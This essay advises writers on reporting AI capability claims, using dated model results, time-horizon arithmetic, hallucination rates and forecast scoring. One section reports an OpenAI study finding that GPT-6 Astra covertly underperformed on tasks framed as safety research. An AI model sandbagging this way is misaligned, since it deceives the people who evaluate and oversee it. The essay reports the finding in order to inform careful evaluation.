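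The rule would improve one account of a METR test published in November 2026, in which models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's staff judged them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), "not one AI-designed evaluation was considered useful by METR employees". This is good evidence of a weakness, but the sentence names no model, so in 2028 someone could quote it as a fact about systems that did not exist when METR ran the test. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models, which leaves out any stronger ones that companies have not released. The task was a normal part of AI research and was not designed to trick the models. A better sentence would be: "In tests published in November 2026, none of the public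 models METR tried could design an evaluation that its staff found useful, although the task was not meant to trick the models." Adding the models' names would improve it further.

The second part of the rule is the hardest to follow, because a model that trails overall can still lead in one field. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but first at building interactive 3D scenes. A writer reporting that a model failed at 3D work should therefore compare it with Astra rather than Fable 5.2.

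Bowman deliberately left successes out of the rule because reported failures usually go out of date faster. But reported successes can go out of date too. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on one software benchmark because it more often left key facts out of its answers. A company that bought the new model because of the old one's score might be disappointed. Bowman's reasoning justifies extra care with failures, but it takes only a few words to name the model in a claim of success too.

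### What one success or one failure proves

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, because "can" means only that it succeeds under some set of conditions. A success isn't genuine if the model had memorised the answer or a person quietly supplied it. One failure proves very little, because saying that a model cannot do the task means that it fails under every set of conditions, and nobody can try them all.

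A single success or failure does not show how reliable the model is. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^n.

| True success rate | At least one success in ten attempts | Ten successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Practically none |
| 20% | 89% | Practically none |
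| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Practically certain | 35% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 90% |

If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an enthusiast who tries ten times will probably get a success to post online, and a sceptic who tries once will probably get a failure. Both can publish true reports about the same model on the same day and still accuse each other of dishonesty.

METR's test suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone could fairly summarize this result as "it can do most day-long tasks" or as "it can rarely be trusted with a day-long task", so a reader needs both numbers.

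Which number matters more depends on the decision. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a guide for European policymakers, argues that people who want to know whether AI could transform society should look more at the peaks of its ability than at the valleys, such as failing to count the r's in "strawberry", because people can choose to use AI only where it is strong. This is right when the user can discard bad attempts, as a mathematician with a proof checker can, and so can a criminal. But it is wrong for a hospital that runs a system on every patient, and CFG concedes that valleys can do great harm when people misapply a model on a large scale.

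### Elicitation and claims that a model is harmless

A failure may also reflect how a model was tested more than what it can do. GPT-3's score on the Delphi test rose sharply once someone gave it a few examples and a better prompt. Developers have since given models tools, such as software for running commands, and a model tested without them may do much worse.

Researchers cannot always retest a model later. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models for which it had time horizons. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. A researcher who reports a failure should therefore publish the prompts, tools and limits on time or spending straight away, while others can still try to get a better result from the model.

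Models can also underperform on tasks they are able to do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. A tester who used only the safety version would have understated the model's ability by more than a third, and would have seen nothing wrong with the prompt or the tools.

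These difficulties matter most when a company states that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Hype critics usually accuse companies of exaggerating, but here a company has a reason to understate, because a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon needs fewer safeguards and can go on sale sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability, and others for hacking and for AI that improves itself. A conclusion that a model falls below one of these levels is a claim about what it cannot do, so its strength depends on how hard the testers tried to disprove it.

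Suppose testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this (at the 95% level) is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n once n is large. With ten attempts, p could be as high as 26%. With 100 it could be 3%, and with 300 it could be 1%. On one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts while every other model failed all ten. One of those other models could have had a true success rate of 20% and still failed every time, since the chance of that is about 11%.

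A low success rate is not very reassuring if attempts are cheap. At 2% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the institute's hardest network was $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

A company should write, for example, "our testers failed to get the model to do this in 300 attempts", and say what tools the testers had, whether they had switched off the safeguards, and whether they tried training the model further. This is less comforting than "the model cannot do this", but an outsider can use it to decide what to try next. The statement also needs a date, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, so a claim about what it cannot do can become false even if the developer never changes it.

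### The arithmetic of delay

If a time horizon doubles every d months, a result that is m months old is out by a factor of

2^(m/d)

The table applies this to a slower and a faster doubling time, both taken from Williams.

| Age of the result | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 |
| 36 months | 35 | 512 |

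In the bottom row, the test is three years old. If it found that models could manage ten-minute tasks, a reader should expect current models to manage tasks of nearly six hours at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a one-year-old result is too low by a factor of 8. In the median comparison of language models published in 2026, the newest model tested was about a year and a half old, so the third row describes a typical paper.

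The same formula gives a claim an expiry date. If the best model can complete tasks of H hours and a critic writes that no model can complete tasks of L hours, the claim should last for about

d × log₂(L/H) months

Suppose the best model completes five-hour tasks half the time, and a critic writes that no model can complete 40-hour tasks that often. Task length would have to double three times to reach 40 hours, so the claim should hold for about 21 months at the slower rate and 12 months at the faster one. The critic could print both expiry dates next to the claim.

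The doubling time also changes, so an estimate of it needs a date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. At these rates, a one-year-old result would be out of date by a factor of about 6.5, 3.9 or 3.3, respectively.

The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every time horizon leaves the ratio between an old model and a new one unchanged, so "about eight times longer than last year"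 is a safer statement than "12 hours". Over a long delay, though, even a 10% error in the doubling time would change the factor of 35 to anything from about 26 to 52.

A factor of 35 also does not mean that models are 35 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Readers can infer from the arithmetic that an old result is probably obsolete, but not how much harder the newly possible tasks are.

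A METR time horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress even at the faster rate of one doubling every four months. The comparison shows that "AI can do a day's work" is an overclaim if the evidence is a day-long benchmark task. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because real projects are messier than benchmark tasks and the companies may define success differently.

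### Empiricists and extrapolators

A writer can avoid this arithmetic by reporting only what someone has already tested. In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". His example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint arguing that METR's apparent exponential was really an S-curve, about to level off after its rapid rise. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and Hammond writes that these showed the trend was continuing.

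The two words in his title are useful names for two kinds of statement. An empiricist says what tested models have done, and an extrapolator says where the trend will lead. Hammond's example shows how an empirical claim about a limit can fail within hours. But it does not show that extrapolation is safe, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential early on. In the simplest version, a time horizon H with a ceiling K grows at the rate

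r × H × (1 − H/K)

At 5% of the ceiling, growth is still 95% as fast as on a pure exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% as fast. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to show a 5% slowdown. The new models were strong evidence against a plateau in February 2026, but weak evidence about whether one would come later.

Published measurements are never quite current. METR warns that it may not measure a new model until some time after its release, or may not measure it at all. It is probably best to give both the latest measurement, with its date, and a projection from the trend, and to keep the two distinct, for example, "The best model METR had measured by March could do X. If the trend has continued, the best model can now do Y."

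### "Language models make things up"

Many deflationary critiques include the claim that language models make things up. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures how often a model guesses at a factual question when it does not know the answer, and calls this the model's hallucination rate. The figures below come from the company's November article and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026).

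| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The statement is true of every model in the table, but the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest. Someone who applied their experience of GPT-6.2 Astra to Argon would be far too suspicious, and doing the reverse would make them too trusting. Newer models are not always better. Astra's rate rose from 50% to 59% between versions, and Carbon guesses more than Argon did.

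The number also needs its definition. A newspaper might report that GPT-6.2 Astra "makes up 59% of its answers", which is false, because the rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly. If a is the share it answers correctly and h is its guess rate, the share of all questions that it gets wrong is

(1 − a) × h

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and 11% of the other 42% incorrectly, so it got nearly 5 questions in 100 wrong and declined to answer about 37. Argon answered 48% correctly, got about 2 in 100 wrong and declined about 50. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy below only Claude Fable 5.2's. If Astra was at least as accurate as Carbon, it got at most about 25 questions in 100 wrong, which is still a lot but far fewer than 59.

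These figures can help someone choose between the two models, which the general claim that "language models make things up" cannot. Carbon gives ten more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon, and about two and a half more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better model only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may well be true in a pharmacy but probably isn't in a pub quiz.

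### Developers' accounts of their own progress

Google DeepMind's public statements in autumn 2026 suggest that even AI companies find it hard to tell how quickly their own systems are changing. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab credited an unusually good score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster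 Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements could both be true, although they sound contradictory. Suppose progress becomes harder, so that the same staff would now achieve only 80% as much each month, and AI makes the staff 25% more productive. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the index would rise at the old rate, and AI would be a major reason why it had not slowed down. People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, from AI that helps engineers write code to AI that designs its successors with hardly any human help. Something may also have changed between October and late November. A reader cannot choose between these explanations, because neither statement specifies how fast the lab would have progressed without AI.

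Better access does not necessarily settle such questions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it as a whole. Any report of the much-quoted estimate that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic therefore needs to include that uncertainty, the company's name and the month.

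The companies also disagree about what to measure. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A limit needs a yardstick, and they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next in a text of N tokens, its perplexity is

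exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it doesn't require anyone to invent harder tasks each time models improve, and it picks up small gains that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. If reinforcement learning makes a model better at proving theorems but not at predicting text, a lab that had reached the limit could use it to keep improving its model without appearing to.

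On 5 December, METR offered a possible reason why OpenAI's perplexity data had departed from their earlier trend while two broader indices of ability, Epoch AI's ECI and another called MCI, had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Perplexity measures one prediction at a time, but a model solves a hard problem by writing a long piece of reasoning. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. If one can recognise a failed attempt and start again, up to 20 attempts in all, it will solve the problem 64% of the time, but perplexity might not distinguish the two models. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

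Even the companies that build these models disagree about whether progress has recently accelerated, so journalists and professors should not write as though the answer were obvious. But the disagreement is about the rate of progress and how to express it, so it doesn't support the claim that there has been none.

### Dates, ranges and scores

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is a good model for public claims, even though it was wrong. She specified the measure, the success rate and the deadline. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her forecast could be scored, unlike a prediction that agents would "soon work for days at a time", so she could see by March that it was too low and publish a new guess of more than 100 hours.

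Both ends of her range also differ from the median by a factor of roughly 1.6, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling. A range of "plus or minus ten hours" would leave too little room at the top. Todd made a related mistake with benchmarks, not fully appreciating that, on the curve models were following, a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The ranges in three of his five formal forecasts contained the actual result, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

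Stated probabilities let readers compare forecasters fairly afterwards. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If one critic gives AI a 1% chance of doing a certain job by the end of 2027 and another gives it 20%, they will score about 0.98 and 0.64 if AI does the job by then, and 0.0001 and 0.04 if it does not.

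| Stated chance | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The confident critic scores slightly better than the cautious one if nothing happens and much worse if something does. If the true chance is 20%, the confident critic should expect an average score of 0.196 and the cautious one 0.16, where lower is better. A critic who really is 99% sure should say so, and will score better over many predictions if that confidence is justified. The method penalises people for expressing either more or less confidence than their record justifies, and it applies equally to an executive who promises that AI will do the job by Christmas.

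A critic who writes that a particular model failed in March, and publishes the exact test, can ask the company to run that test on its new model and show the results. If the company refuses, or the new model fails, the criticism is stronger than before. Hype critics could object that dated claims help the companies, which can answer that the new model is better, so that the critic has to start again. But a company can give the same answer to an undated claim, and then the critic looks ignorant as well as out of date.

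A more serious objection is that the public will never see the caveats. METR has published long explanations of its time horizon chart, but people still often misinterpret it, according to MIT Technology Review. Headlines can leave out even a one-word qualification, so they are unlikely to include a confidence interval. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Carbon had the second-lowest guess rate of any model, after Argon. A week later, Tom's Hardware described Carbon as "the least likely to hallucinate" in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026).

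This is a good argument against long caveats and against putting caveats in a separate paragraph at the end, but a weaker one against specific sentences. "GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at 59% of the questions it couldn't answer" is short enough for a newspaper, and an editor who shortens it will probably cut the end, not the model's name. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, so in many cases researchers had removed the qualification before any journalist saw the paper. An abstract can at least name the model. If there is room for only one qualification, it should be that name, because readers can use it to look up when the model came out and what has replaced it.
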